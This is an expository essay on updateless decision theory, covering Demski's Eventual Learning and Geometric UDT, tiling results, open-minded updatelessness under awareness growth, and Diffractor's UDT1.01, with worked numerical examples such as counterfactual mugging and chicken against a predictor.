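Demski uses Eventual Learning to show that UDT can fail to learn, even though its supposed solutions to decision problems assume that the agent has learned which problem it faces. He doesn't present Eventual Learning as a requirement of rationality. He leaves open whether any prior is broad enough to allow learning about problems like counterfactual mugging and still satisfies Learning-UDT under the ordinary updateless procedure.

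### Two remedies and their costs

There are two ways to make an updateless agent learn. One is to change the decision theory so that the agent eventually updates on every observation, as in Eventual Learning. The other is to keep UDT and choose a prior that limits how much one branch can influence another. Demski has an imaginary critic object to both.

The critic says that an agent that updates will want to change itself into one that doesn't. The weekly payments show how strong this incentive can be. With d = 0.999, an agent that stops paying after 99 weeks gives up about 91% of the available $4.95 million, judged by the prior. In week 50, the agent still judges by P₀, so it would bind itself to keep paying after week 99 if Omega's simulation would do the same.

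Limiting influence in the prior avoids this conflict, but the critic asks why we should expect the limit to hold in the real world. If it doesn't, the agent has been designed to hold false beliefs. Demski concedes that nothing in reality rules out weekly muggings or Lizard Worlds. He defends the limit as a working assumption, like learning theory's assumption that there are no traps (mistakes an agent can never recover from). Traps do exist, but an agent that takes every possible trap seriously can't safely explore, so theorists often set them aside to study how learning works. Demski also suspects that an agent with limited computing power could believe in only a limited number of links between branches.

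This defence is reasonable for proving theorems about learning, but it helps less when an agent must decide whether to pay Omega this week, because the agent needs to know whether the assumption is true.

Demski replied to the argument about self-modification that nobody had shown UDT to be stable either. He knew of no *tiling* theorem for it, meaning a proof that an agent using UDT would not want to change how it decides. He also thought an agent with a broad prior would probably modify itself, because if he could see that UDT has trouble learning, the agent could too.

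A commenter thought such a theorem was probably false, because deciding early to program an action may be evidence of different things than taking the action later. For example, a human who decides what an AI should do in a thousand years probably resembles other humans, while the AI making that decision for itself may resemble other very advanced AIs. From the human's point of view, the AI would then be acting on correlations that the human's decision doesn't have. Demski replied that the useful question is which assumptions make UDT stable, and that assuming this case away seemed acceptable. The commenter agreed that this assumption would probably be enough, but thought it was a big one to make about real agents.

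By March 2025, Demski and colleagues had proved that a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof assumes that a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour, not on how the agent arrives at it. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is then a policy without it that produces the same behaviour and so has the same value.

They find this result unsatisfying because a UDT 1.1 agent chooses its whole policy at once and so never has to trust a later decision. Their theorem for UDT 1.0, which considers one decision at a time, needs two stronger assumptions: a modification can change only one entry of the policy, and the agent must value its best future choice at least as highly as if it already knew that choice. They compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. A follow-up, *Tiling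 Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, claims to weaken the second assumption by allowing an error that shrinks to zero on average as the agent learns.

These theorems weaken Demski's 2024 reply to the critic. An agent judges a possible modification by its own prior, and by that standard its current policy is already the best, even if the prior gives a lot of weight to the lizards in his example. The theorem wouldn't apply if the lizards rewarded the act of updating itself, but they reward what the agent does on Earth, which satisfies the assumption about outward behaviour. A UDT 1.1 agent would keep obeying them without wanting to change, so stability is a poor test of whether an updateless agent learns well.

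### Letting the hypotheses bargain

Demski's 2024 essay also sketches a proposal, which he credits to Scott Garrabrant and a researcher known as Diffractor. It treats the hypotheses in the prior like people with different interests who bargain over the policy, instead of weighting each by its probability. A hypothesis such as Lizard World might then get less influence because it demands too much.

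Demski illustrates this with the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over the fallback each would get without a deal. Omega visits five times, using the same coin toss each time. The agent starts with $500, and the fallback is $0 for both sides. The table gives Demski's figures, with an added column for the ordinary average.

| Payments | Final wealth on heads | Final wealth on tails | Average | Product |
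|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | $5,450 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | $10,400 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | $15,350 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | $20,300 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | $25,250 | 0 |

The product is highest if the agent pays twice, while an ordinary updateless agent pays all five times. So bargaining can justify paying for a while and then stopping. But this result assumes a fallback of $0, and the agent would have $500 in either branch if it never paid. If the fallback is $500, the agent in the tails branch can only lose from a deal and should reject it. Demski notes that in a single mugging the agent in the heads branch has nothing to offer the agent in the tails branch, and he imagines these payments as part of a larger bargain.

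In *Geometric UDT* (2025), he turns the idea into a definite rule. The fallback π₀ is the policy that an updating agent would follow. Among all policies π, the agent chooses the one that maximises the product, over the hypotheses H, of

E[U | H, π] − E[U | H, π₀].

Whether the agent pays can depend on whether heads and tails belong to the same hypothesis. If they do, paying Omega gains that hypothesis $4,950 on average, and the agent pays every week forever. If they are separate hypotheses, paying leaves tails worse off than the fallback would, so the agent never pays. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, however, the agent pays even if they are separate, because paying on both sides gains each hypothesis $9,900.

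Demski's later essay *Coherent Care* accepts this kind of dependence. There, the division represents the agent's moral uncertainty, its uncertainty about what it should care about. An agent may refuse counterfactual mugging if it cares only about the real world and treats how the coin landed as part of what determines which world is real. Without such a division, the agent follows ordinary UDT. Demski says he hasn't worked out the details.

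Geometric UDT protects Earth from lizards that want the agent to throw away $1,000 there, because that would leave Earth worse off than the fallback, but not from the lizards in Demski's original example. An updating agent refuses Omega, so the fallback already gives those lizards what they want. If the agent paid, Earth would gain $4,950 but Lizard World would lose its reward, and the bargaining rule doesn't allow a change that benefits one hypothesis and harms another. The agent therefore refuses to pay, however improbable the lizards are.

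### Puppies and rainbows

Demski developed Geometric UDT mainly for an AI that has to learn what humans value. In his example, the AI starts out thinking it equally likely that humans value puppies or rainbows, and it can find out which within seconds. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, and making the wrong thing is worth nothing.

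If each hypothesis assigns value only to what happens in its own world, the best updateless policy is to find out what humans value and make that. This policy has an ex ante value of 95, compared with 50 for always making rainbows. UDT and updating lead to the same choice here because the branches don't influence each other.

The result changes if the values under each hypothesis also apply to what the AI would make in the other world. Demski calls such hypotheses *nosy neighbours*, a name he credits to Diffractor. If humans value puppies in this way, they want the AI to make puppies even in the world where humans value rainbows.

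| Policy | Value if humans value puppies | Value if humans value rainbows | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 180 | 0 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Make what humans value | 90 | 100 | 95 |
| Make what they don't value | 90 | 100 | 95 |

An updateless AI now makes rainbows everywhere, even after learning that humans value puppies. What it makes in one world affects the utility of the other, as the agent's payment to Omega does, but no predictor is involved here.

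Geometric UDT prevents this because always making rainbows would produce less value under the puppy hypothesis than an AI that updates would. One commenter thought that making rainbows was still correct, reasoning that if value under each hypothesis doesn't depend on which world is real, there is no point in finding out, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski replied that if the odds represent uncertainty about humans' true values, making only rainbows would be an avoidable catastrophe for humans who value puppies.

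He also argued that Geometric UDT is better by humans' true values, whatever those are. This is true only in comparison with an updating AI, and in this example Geometric UDT does no better than one. If humans value rainbows, always making rainbows is worth 200, while making what they value is worth 100. The choice is between the highest ex ante value and a guarantee for each hypothesis, and the commenter is right that a person who trusts the prior doesn't need the guarantee.

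Demski acknowledges a further flaw in the proposal. If two hypotheses imply exactly opposite preferences over policies, no policy can improve on the fallback under both, so the product of gains is zero at best. The agent then has no reason to prefer a policy that would improve on the fallback under every other hypothesis. Demski suggests requiring agreement only from a sufficiently large coalition of hypotheses, but doesn't say how to choose it.

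### Learning and strategic advantage

Six months before Demski's 2024 essay, Martín Soto argued in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that every piece of information presents an agent with a trade-off. If the agent lets its actions depend on the information, it can respond better to its situation. But it loses the advantages of acting on a plan that ignores the information, and other agents may be able to exploit its response.

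He illustrates this with chicken, a game in which each player can be aggressive or yield, and both suffer badly if neither yields. A player who finds out what the other is doing, and yields to aggression, never ends up in a conflict. But an opponent who knows this can commit to aggression and win every time. A player who ignores the opponent's move can't be exploited this way, but may start a conflict.

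Suppose winning is worth 10, yielding to an aggressive player is worth 0, mutual yielding is worth 5 to each player, and conflict costs each player 100. A player who must commit in advance and thinks the other will yield with probability y should be aggressive if 110y − 100 > 5y, which is true when y is above about 0.95. If two updateless players both start out 97% sure that the other will yield, aggression is the best choice by each player's prior, so both commit to it and each lose 100.

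Yudkowsky correctly replied that an updateless agent, which responds to information as its past self would have wanted, never needs to stay ignorant of anything. Soto gives the example of a quiz show that asks about the same digit of π that Omega uses. The agent can follow a single policy of answering correctly on the show and paying Omega regardless of the digit, so it loses nothing by knowing the digit. An agent that pays every week can likewise be certain that the coin landed tails.

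Soto accepted this, but pointed out that the agent must still use its prior to decide which information to act on, before it knows which situations it will face. Soto also pointed out that agents with different priors may choose policies that lead to bad outcomes when combined. Yudkowsky's reply doesn't remove this difficulty. In Lizard World, the agent responds to the news that it is on Earth exactly as its past self wanted, but its past self thought it had an even chance of meeting lizards.

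One reader argued in the comments on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that there is no general way to tell which updates are safe, because another agent might punish any of them. Demski answered that an agent facing many similar decisions can accept some of Omega's offers and refuse others, and so get part of the benefit of not updating without giving up too much in any one branch. The reader replied that the conflict is just as strong for each separate decision.

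Stopping the weekly payments after 99 weeks is worse than paying forever by the original prior, and worse than never paying by the updated probabilities. Stopping partway is best only by some other standard, such as a bargain between the branches or an aversion to large losses in either branch. Demski has not settled on a standard. The forum's page on *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which he last edited in May 2026, still describes UDT as a theory that "in some senses, does not learn".

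## When experience reveals a possibility the prior left out

An updateless agent can go wrong because of what its prior leaves out, as well as because of what it contains, such as Lizard World. The agent may choose a policy and then discover a possibility to which it had given no probability because it had never thought of it. Philosophers call such a discovery *awareness growth*.

Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin ask what an updateless agent should do when it discovers a possibility its prior left out in *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a 2023 essay whose main idea Demski later defended. They worry about *commitment races*, in which each side gains by committing before the other does, as in Soto's game of chicken. Such a race gives an agent a reason to commit before it has thought things through, and they fear that early advanced AI systems will do so.

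### Chicken against a predictor

In their version of chicken, a predictor moves first and either dares (acts aggressively) or swerves (yields). Alice (not the card player) sees his move and then makes her own. The predictor knows her whole policy and chooses his best response to it. Alice gets 0 if only she dares, −1 if only the predictor dares, and −10 if both do.

If Alice would swerve after seeing her opponent dare, he dares and she gets −1. If she would still dare, he swerves and she gets 0. Once he has dared, swerving gets her 9 more than daring would, so an updating Alice swerves and gets −1. An updateless Alice plans to dare whatever he does, and gets 0.

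The paper then adds a "crazy" predictor, who dares whatever Alice's policy is. He needn't be irrational, since he might have committed to daring because of some principle of fairness, for instance, or made a mistake. Let p be the prior probability that the predictor is crazy.

| Alice's plan if the predictor dares | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 | −10p |
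| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Alice should plan to swerve if p is above 1/10. Below that, the problem resembles counterfactual mugging. If p is 0.05 and Alice plans to dare, a predictor who dares must be crazy, because a normal one would have swerved. She then knows that daring means a crash, and the best policy still tells her to dare. (This example and the later calculations without a named source are additions to the essays.)

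### A new prior instead of an update

Now suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She is certain the predictor is normal, so she plans to dare. Then the predictor dares, which her prior ruled out, and the surprise makes her think of the crazy type.

She can't reach that hypothesis by conditioning, which only redistributes probability among possibilities she already had. Pettigrew gives an example in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* Suppose you think your friend Jan is a liberal with probability 3/12, a centrist with probability 2/12 and a conservative with probability 7/12. If you learn that Jan isn't a conservative, conditioning gives 3/5 for liberal and 2/5 for centrist. But if you learn nothing about Jan and only acquire the concept of a leftist, conditioning doesn't tell you how to spread your beliefs over four possibilities instead of three.

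A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to its policy. It can't always do this, because it might discover a rule that forbids the action it had planned. An *open-minded* agent writes a new prior over the enlarged set of possibilities, using the probabilities it now thinks it should have assigned at the start. It then follows whichever policy consistent with its past actions has the highest ex ante value under the new prior.

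The open-minded Alice still doesn't update on the predictor's move. The move gives her the idea of a crazy predictor, but she doesn't treat it as evidence that she is facing one. Her action therefore depends on the value of p in her new prior.

| Alice's method after seeing the predictor dare | p = 0.05 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | Dare | Dare |
| Open-minded | Dare | Swerve |
| Updating | Swerve | Swerve |

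In the earlier problems, an updateless agent used one prior in every branch, but here the prior depends on the branch. If the predictor swerves, Alice never thinks of crazy predictors and still values the plan of daring at 0. If he dares, she values the same plan at −10p. Both are ex ante values that cover every branch she can conceive of, so what she experiences in one branch changes her valuation of all of them.

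Her policy must also cover the case where the predictor has dared and she has thought of crazy predictors. A normal predictor considers that part of her policy too. If she would swerve in that case, he dares, because he knows that daring will make her think of crazy predictors.

Another approach is to reserve some probability for a *catch-all* hypothesis, such as "something I haven't thought of". Many philosophers consider such hypotheses defective and conclude that standard Bayesian theory can't handle awareness growth. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, Chloé de Canson argues that the theory can, because becoming aware of something amounts to refining possibilities the agent already had.

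Suppose Alice reserves 0.05 for unknown kinds of predictor. If she later thinks of the crazy type and only divides up that 0.05, p can't be more than 0.05, and she dares. If she now thinks she should have given crazy predictors 0.2, an open-minded Alice swerves. In the essay's comments, one of the authors agrees that a catch-all could prevent some bad commitments, but points out that Alice still has to choose between these two standards.

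### The value of a revocable commitment

A commenter on the essay objects that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. A player who is almost certain she is moving first against a rational opponent should commit to daring. If she can still back out, her opponent may commit as well, and then she has to swerve. The commenter adds that Alice can't expect to discover that crazy opponents are more common than she thinks, because if she did, she should already believe it.

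The author replies that Alice follows the policy that would have been best under the prior she should have had. An agent that knows it hasn't thought of everything has good reason to defer to a later self that has thought of more. The author concedes that such an agent sometimes loses to exploiters. As for what Alice can expect, she had no expectations about crazy opponents to revise, because she had never thought of them.

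The two sides measure value by different priors. Under Alice's original prior, a policy of revising and swerving loses her 1, since normal predictors dare against it. Under a new prior with p at 0.2, the same policy is worth −1 and always daring is worth −2. The author's reply is convincing if Alice accepts the new prior, because she no longer has a reason to use the old one.

The argument for open-mindedness is less convincing at the outset. If Alice foresaw that a surprise would make her swerve, but still believed that every predictor was normal, she would want to make herself closed-minded. *Open-Minded Updatelessness* leaves open when an agent would choose closed-mindedness. The authors think at least one of three things would have to be true: open-mindedness takes more computation, it may lead the agent to beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse, or others respond differently to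 open-minded agents.

Philosophers have also debated whether losses like Alice's count against a theory. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one. Eating the whole apple is worth 1 to her, but she loses 10 if she accepts infinitely many pieces. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off taking each one, so she takes them all and ends with −9. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame this on her inability to bind herself to a plan, not on the theory she follows, but Meacham rejects that defence.

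Alice doesn't need it if she has settled on p = 0.2. Eve's beliefs lead her to take all the pieces, yet given those same beliefs, she would bind herself to take fewer. Alice, given her new prior, would not want to have been bound to dare.

### Choosing what the agent becomes aware of

A normal predictor can take advantage of an open-minded Alice by daring, which makes her think of crazy predictors and swerve. The authors call an agent *exploitable* if an adversary does best by increasing the agent's awareness, and the agent's new policy does worse against that adversary than its old one would have.

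With p at 0.2, Alice loses 1 to normal predictors 80% of the time and saves 9 against crazy ones 20% of the time, so she gains 1 on average. The authors also define a more cautious agent, which revises its policy only if doing so doesn't make it exploitable. In chicken, this agent always dares and gets a value of −2 instead of −1. The authors show that an agent can't always both avoid exploitation and follow the best policy under its new prior, and they prefer the exploitable version.

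Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the original post on commitment races, doubts that this solves the problem. People could commit to strange strategies so that others would become aware of them, form new priors and give in. A victim who had never thought of a threat wouldn't update on receiving it, but would become aware of the possibility and still give in.

One of the essay's authors replies that such an agent is no worse off than if it had known of the possibility from the start, since it would have chosen to yield then too. On this view, others have an incentive to make the agent aware only of things it would have wanted to know.

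The reply works against a predictor who merely acts crazy. His behaviour can't raise p, because the open-minded Alice doesn't count it as evidence. But he may be able to choose which possibilities she learns about. Suppose a fully informed Alice would assign probability 0.7 to normal predictors, 0.1 to crazy ones and 0.2 to "bullies". A bully swerves if she would dare. Otherwise he dares, and takes enough from her to leave her with −5. Daring is then worth −1, and swerving is worth 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−5) = −1.8, so she should dare.

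If Alice has thought of crazy predictors but not of bullies, and still considers normal ones seven times as likely as crazy ones, p is 0.125. Daring now seems worth −1.25 and swerving −1, so she swerves. By the fully informed prior, she would have done better to learn about both types or neither. A normal predictor therefore gains by telling her about crazy predictors but not about bullies. In the card game, Bob could allow for what Alice might be hiding because he knew which cards existed, but here Alice can't list the possibilities that a predictor is keeping from her.

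The share of crazy predictors may also depend on her policy. The commenter who objected to revocable commitments points out that a crazy opponent is interchangeable with a normal one who committed first. Suppose that 5% of predictors dare regardless, and another 30% would commit to daring only against someone they expected to swerve. Daring is worth −0.5 and swerving −1, so Alice should dare. If she counts all 35% as crazy in her new prior, she calculates −3.5 for daring and swerves. As in the happy dance, she needs the probability of each branch given each policy.

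### Two candidates for the human prior

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* reaches a similar view from a designer's position. Demski imagines that people know exactly what humans value and can build a working UDT agent, but still have to give it a prior. His imaginary critic recommends the human prior, because an AI with a broader prior would sacrifice human interests for the sake of worlds that humans don't believe in, and an AI whose prior already included too much knowledge would turn down bargains that humans would endorse.

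But people don't know exactly what their prior is, so the AI would have to work it out by studying them. Suppose the designers have narrowed it down to P₁ and P₂ and can't tell which is right, but the AI will be able to. If the AI acts on an even mixture of the two, the result is a catastrophe by the standards of P₁. The critic agrees that the AI should update on which prior is right.

Demski then applies this to people. Anyone who wants to be updateless must choose a prior but is still learning which one to choose, so they should update about that choice even if they remain updateless about other things. He describes this as uncertainty about which beliefs we endorse, not about which beliefs we have.

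A commenter asked why the AI would need to update at all. Suppose opening one envelope gains $100, opening the other loses $10,000, and a long computation reveals which is which. A UDT agent does the computation if it has time, and otherwise opens neither. It could treat P₁ and P₂ the same way, with a separate policy entry for each finding.

That works unless one candidate prior gives weight to what the AI does after finding that the other is right. Suppose that, after confirming P₁, the AI can take an action that loses 1,000 according to P₁ but gains 3,000 according to P₂. Under the even mixture, the action's expected value is ½ × (−1,000) + ½ × 3,000 = 1,000, so the AI takes it even though it knows that P₁ is right. Demski's example therefore depends on the same kind of influence that led the AI to make rainbows for people who valued puppies.

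### What makes a prior right

Demski's critic objects that priors are subjective, so an agent must trust its own. He cites Ben Levinstein's work on measuring the value of beliefs by how well they guide later decisions. By that measure, an agent expects its current beliefs to do best.

Demski replies that this holds only against alternatives the agent can write out in full. A patient may think that her doctor's probabilities are better than her own without knowing what they are. If P_A is her probability function and P_B the doctor's, she defers to the doctor by setting

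P_A(X | P_B(X) = y) = y.

The critic answers that she can condition on the doctor's figure when she hears it. If she thinks the figure is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, her own probability is 0.5, and it rises to 0.9 when the doctor says 0.9. This is ordinary updating, but an updateless agent would treat the figure as one more observation and keep its prior.

Demski responds that P_A would have to contain every form P_B might take, which may be impossible if P_B is at least as large as P_A. This fits Alice's situation well, because she can't have had probabilities for what she would later believe about a kind of predictor she had never imagined.

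Accuracy can't be the standard for an updateless agent's prior. After a coin lands tails, the most accurate probability for heads is zero, and an agent with that prior never pays Omega. Demski notes that strict subjectivists don't think any coin is really fair, because even odds describe someone's beliefs rather than the coin. But calling Omega's coin fair assumes that a prior of one half is in some sense correct.

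He suggests calling a toss fair if it belongs naturally to a sequence in which the fraction of heads settles near one half and there is no other pattern he could exploit. This is reasonable for coins but gives Alice little guidance, since it is unclear which sequence her predictor belongs to. If she always dares, the sequence of predictors who dare against her contains only crazy ones.

Pettigrew points out that some philosophers already have an answer to awareness growth. They hold that a given body of evidence permits only one rational set of probabilities, so "the prior she should have had" has a definite meaning. For everyone else, the most promising rule is *Reverse Bayesianism*, which keeps the ratios between the probabilities of old possibilities unchanged. The rule doesn't help Alice, who started with only one possibility, and it doesn't set the probability of a new possibility.

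Pettigrew also rejects the rule itself. Suppose you give liberal, centrist and conservative a probability of 1/3 each, then learn that there are two kinds of liberal. You might reasonably give all four positions 1/4, which makes Jan twice as likely to be a liberal as a conservative. Alice faces the same difficulty. If she divides her belief evenly between normal and crazy predictors, p is 1/2 and she swerves, but if she distinguishes ten kinds of normal predictor, p is 1/11 and she dares.

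Pettigrew examines six arguments for conditioning and finds that they lead to different conclusions when he extends them to awareness growth. Some support a norm he calls Anything Goes, under which any new probabilities are acceptable. He concludes that reason constrains our response to new possibilities much less than our response to new evidence.

If he is right, open-mindedness may not differ much from updating in practice. By the time Alice chooses p, the predictor has already dared, and swerving would save her 9. She can pick any value above 1/10 and say she should have believed it all along. A normal predictor who foresees this will always dare, so she does no better than if she updated. To avoid this, she needs a way of setting p that doesn't depend on what would suit her now.

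Macé and colleagues favour general principles for assigning a prior to any set of possibilities. Alice might, for example, consider how evolution would shape the opponents she could meet. A subjectivist can accept this by saying that the right prior is the one that follows from Alice's own principles, and that she can be mistaken about what follows from them. But Macé and colleagues also want agents to be able to revise their principles on reflection, and a subjectivist must then explain why the new principles are better and not just different.

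In the comments on *Geometric UDT*, Demski offers another reading, in which probabilities in UDT are more like a measure of how much the agent cares about each branch. On this view, someone who is unsure of the right prior is unsure what they care about. *Geometric UDT* distinguishes an agent's "honest" prior from a "fair" one, whose weights come from the bargain between hypotheses, and recommends acting on the fair one. Demski's reading suits the choice between P₁ and P₂, because it is up to humans which bargains they want an AI to make for them. It helps Alice less, because she wants to know how common crazy predictors are as well as how much she cares about meeting one.

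The case is harder in mathematics, where an agent might first hear of a proposition when it learns the proof. To be open-minded, the agent would have to work out what probability it should have given the proposition before it knew the answer. One of the essay's authors agrees that nobody knows how to assign such probabilities, but says every decision theory that relies on priors over logical facts has this problem.

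## Estimating with limited computation how branches affect each other

An agent with a good prior may still be unable to find the best policy, because there are too many policies to compare. Standard theories of rational choice don't address this difficulty because, as Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer point out in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), they assume that an agent can carry out every computation relevant to its decision.

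### Counting the policies

Consider an agent that acts over n steps. At each step, it takes one of two actions and then sees one of two signals. Its history is the list of signals it has seen so far, and its policy needs an entry for every history after which it still has to act. With three steps, there is one such history at the start, two after the first signal and four after the second. A policy therefore has seven entries, and there are 2⁷ = 128 policies. With five steps there are about 2.1 billion policies, and with ten there are about 9 × 10³⁰⁷. (Calculations in this section are additions to the sources, except where a source is named for them.)

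If the branches don't influence each other, the agent can work backwards from the end and compare two actions at each history. Ten steps require only 1,023 comparisons. But if a predictor can respond to any combination of the policy's entries, the agent may have to check every policy. Demski and colleagues conclude that nobody could feasibly build a powerful agent that chooses its whole policy in one big computation, as UDT 1.1 requires.

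Even describing the problem takes too long, because the agent needs the probability of the next signal for each history and policy. That is 7 × 128 = 896 numbers with three steps and about 9 × 10³¹⁰ with ten. Diffractor's *UDT1.01* (2024) points out that an updateless agent therefore takes in an enormous amount of data about its environment. All of this data is in the prior, and nobody explains how it got there.

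UDT1.01 is an unfinished attempt to design an updateless agent with limited computing power. For any policy, one can imagine an environment that rewards that policy and punishes all others, so no shortcut for choosing a policy works in every environment. UDT1.01 therefore doesn't aim to do well in all of them, and the agent has to assume that its own environment has a simpler structure.

### Adding up the effects of separate changes

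The structure Diffractor proposes is *local affineness*. An affine function is a constant plus a weighted sum of its inputs. Let x(k) be the probability that the agent takes the first of its two actions at history k. The environment is locally affine if, for every history h, the probability that the first signal comes next is

c(h) + Σₖ w(h, k) · x(k),

where c and w don't depend on the policy. Changing one entry of the policy then has the same effect on this probability whatever the other entries are, so the agent can add up the effects of separate changes.

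The weight w(h, k) is the influence of the decision at k on what happens after h. It is negative if taking the first action at k makes the first signal less likely. The *influence measure* of h assigns to each k the absolute value of w(h, k). If it is 0.03 at k, switching the action there changes the probability of the next signal after h by three percentage points.

The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, in which Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, is an example with two branches. Suppose Omega predicts both payers and refusers correctly 80% of the time. If the agent pays with probability x on heads and y on tails, Omega pays with probability 0.2 + 0.6y on heads and 0.2 + 0.6x on tails. The decision on tails therefore has an influence of 0.6 on Omega's payment on heads, while the decision on heads has no influence on that payment.

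Paying on heads costs the agent $50 on average and adds ½ × 0.6 × $10,000 = $3,000 through Omega's payment on tails, so it raises the ex ante value by $2,950 whatever the agent does on tails. Paying on tails also raises it by $2,950, whatever the agent does on heads.

| Policy | Ex ante value |
|---|---|
| Refuse on both | $2,000 |
| Pay on one side only | $4,950 |
| Pay on both | $7,900 |

So the agent can choose separately for heads and tails, as it could for the two forecasts in the umbrella problem, even though the branches influence each other.

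This also makes the problem much shorter to describe. With three steps, each of the seven histories needs one constant and seven weights, which makes 56 numbers instead of 896. With ten steps, the agent needs about a million numbers instead of 9 × 10³¹⁰. The general description grows doubly exponentially, because each extra step roughly squares the number of policies, while the locally affine description grows exponentially, roughly quadrupling with each step.

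Diffractor suggests that the agent could track how later decisions affect its present expected utility, rather than how each decision affects every other situation. Similarly, someone may believe that refusing to reveal secrets generally helps without knowing exactly where. For ten steps, this change would reduce the description from a million numbers to on the order of two thousand. The count would still grow exponentially with the number of steps, and Diffractor doesn't know a principled way to reduce it further by grouping similar situations.

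### How much a decision can influence

The affine formula can only be a probability if its value is between 0 and 1. If this holds for every policy, Diffractor calls the environment *strongly* locally affine. The total influence on any one event is then at most 1. The formula's highest value is c plus all the positive weights, and its lowest is c plus all the negative weights. The difference is the sum of the weights' absolute values, which can't be more than 1 because both values are between 0 and 1.

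This rules out an environment that rewards exactly one policy. If the agent follows that policy in the ten-step problem, changing any of its 1,023 entries would lose the reward, so the total influence would be 1,023.

The limit is meant to let the agent outgrow its early ignorance. Diffractor's rule of thumb compares the probability that the agent reaches a history with the influence its decision there has on the start of the problem. If the probability is much higher, the agent mostly tries to make its present situation go well. If the influence is higher, it mostly acts to produce that earlier effect, as judged by its less informed self. After ten fair signals, any particular history has a probability of about 0.001, so an influence of 0.03 outweighs it.

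As the agent sees more signals, its history becomes less and less probable. It can stop deferring to its early self only if the influence of its decisions shrinks even faster. Diffractor suggests requiring that, along every infinite history, the average ratio of influence to probability tends to zero.

Strong local affineness instead guarantees that, for any given event, the expected number of decisions where influence exceeds probability is at most 1. This is because the expected number is the sum of the probabilities of the histories where the agent makes those decisions. Each of these probabilities is smaller than the corresponding influence, and the influences add up to at most 1. But the agent might still defer to its early self indefinitely on a history that it considered very improbable.

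The condition also doesn't stop the weekly payments to Omega, because it limits how many decisions one event can depend on but not how many events there can be. Each payment on heads depends on only one decision on tails, so the influence on it is exactly 1 and the condition holds. But a new payment comes due every week, and the agent pays forever. The lizards that reward a single refusal on Earth satisfy the condition too.

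### Estimates the agent didn't plan for

So far, we have assumed that the agent knows how much influence each decision has. In practice it would have to work this out, and its answer would affect what it does.

Diffractor calls an observation *plannable* if the agent can decide in advance how to respond to it, and *unplanned* if it can't or didn't. Signals from the environment are plannable in the ten-step problem, because the policy has an entry for each history. The results of the agent's own calculations, such as how much its decisions in wartime affect the chance of war, are usually unplanned. The same distinction separates a proof that is one of the policy's inputs from a proof that the agent uses to compare policies.

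The agent therefore learns its estimate of influence across branches in one branch, and that estimate can also be evidence about the others. Suppose that, before Omega's coin toss, the agent thinks there is a 1 in 120 chance that Omega's program responds to its decision on heads with an influence of 0.6, and that otherwise the program ignores that decision. The average influence is 0.005, so a policy of always paying on heads changes the ex ante value by $25 − $50 = −$25. The coin then lands heads, and the agent finishes analysing the program and finds an influence of 0.6.

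The program is the same on both sides of the coin, so the analysis has revealed a fact that both branches share. A plan to pay on heads only if the analysis gives 0.6 would have added $2,950/120, or about $24.58, if Omega predicts what the agent would do after completing the same analysis. As with the appraiser's verdict on the painting, whether the agent should use the information depends on whether Omega's prediction takes that information into account.

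An agent can't make all such estimates plannable by adding entries for them to its policy, because choosing those entries requires further estimates. To choose the entry for "heads, and I estimate the influence at 0.6", the agent has to estimate how its action there affects situations in which it arrives at a different estimate. The enlarged policy doesn't cover this second estimate. If the agent adds entries for it, it needs a third estimate to choose among them, and so on.

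Each round also makes the policy longer. Suppose the agent in the three-step problem reaches one of ten possible estimates before each action. Its policy then needs 10 + 200 + 4,000 = 4,210 entries instead of seven, and choosing them well requires estimates that aren't among the ten.

Diffractor concludes that an agent can't plan its response to everything and has to learn from experience to behave updatelessly. It should still do at least as well as it would by committing to an action in advance and ignoring its later calculations.

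### The decision rule of UDT1.01

When the agent has to act, it first estimates its own policy, including what it would do in other situations. For each available action, it then estimates how quickly the ex ante value would rise if the agent became slightly more likely to take that action in its current situation. It takes the action with the highest estimate, without randomising.

This estimate is a sum of four groups of terms. The agent uses different beliefs for each.

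| Group of terms | Example | Beliefs the agent uses |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on the future | Taking an umbrella keeps the agent dry | Its current beliefs |
| Effects on the past | A driver rescues the agent from a desert because he predicts it will pay him in town | Those of its earlier self, before the driver decides |
| Effects on other branches | Paying on heads makes Omega more likely to pay on tails | Those of its last self that didn't know how the coin would land |
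| Correction for foreseeable mistakes by later selves | An opponent can see an early commitment but can't predict a later choice | Those of the earlier self that foresees the mistake |

The fourth group of terms arises because deciding early can itself be an advantage. An early self normally expects a better-informed later self to choose at least as well. That expectation fails if a simple opponent responds only to commitments it can already see, or if the later self will predictably misjudge its options. Diffractor didn't expect these terms and found them only when deriving the rule.

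The agent relies on its last self before the coin toss to estimate effects on other branches. Later selves know how the coin landed and have no reason to care about the branch where it landed the other way, while earlier selves would prefer to leave the decision to a better-informed self. The agent also can't rely on its counterpart in the other branch, because it may be impossible to work out what the counterpart believes, and the counterpart never had the power to bind the agent.

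The agent gives an earlier plan as much weight as the plan's expected benefit, so a big enough surprise can outweigh it. For example, if paying on heads turns out to cost $7,000 instead of $100, the agent compares an average loss of $3,500 with the $3,000 gain its earlier self estimated, and refuses to pay.

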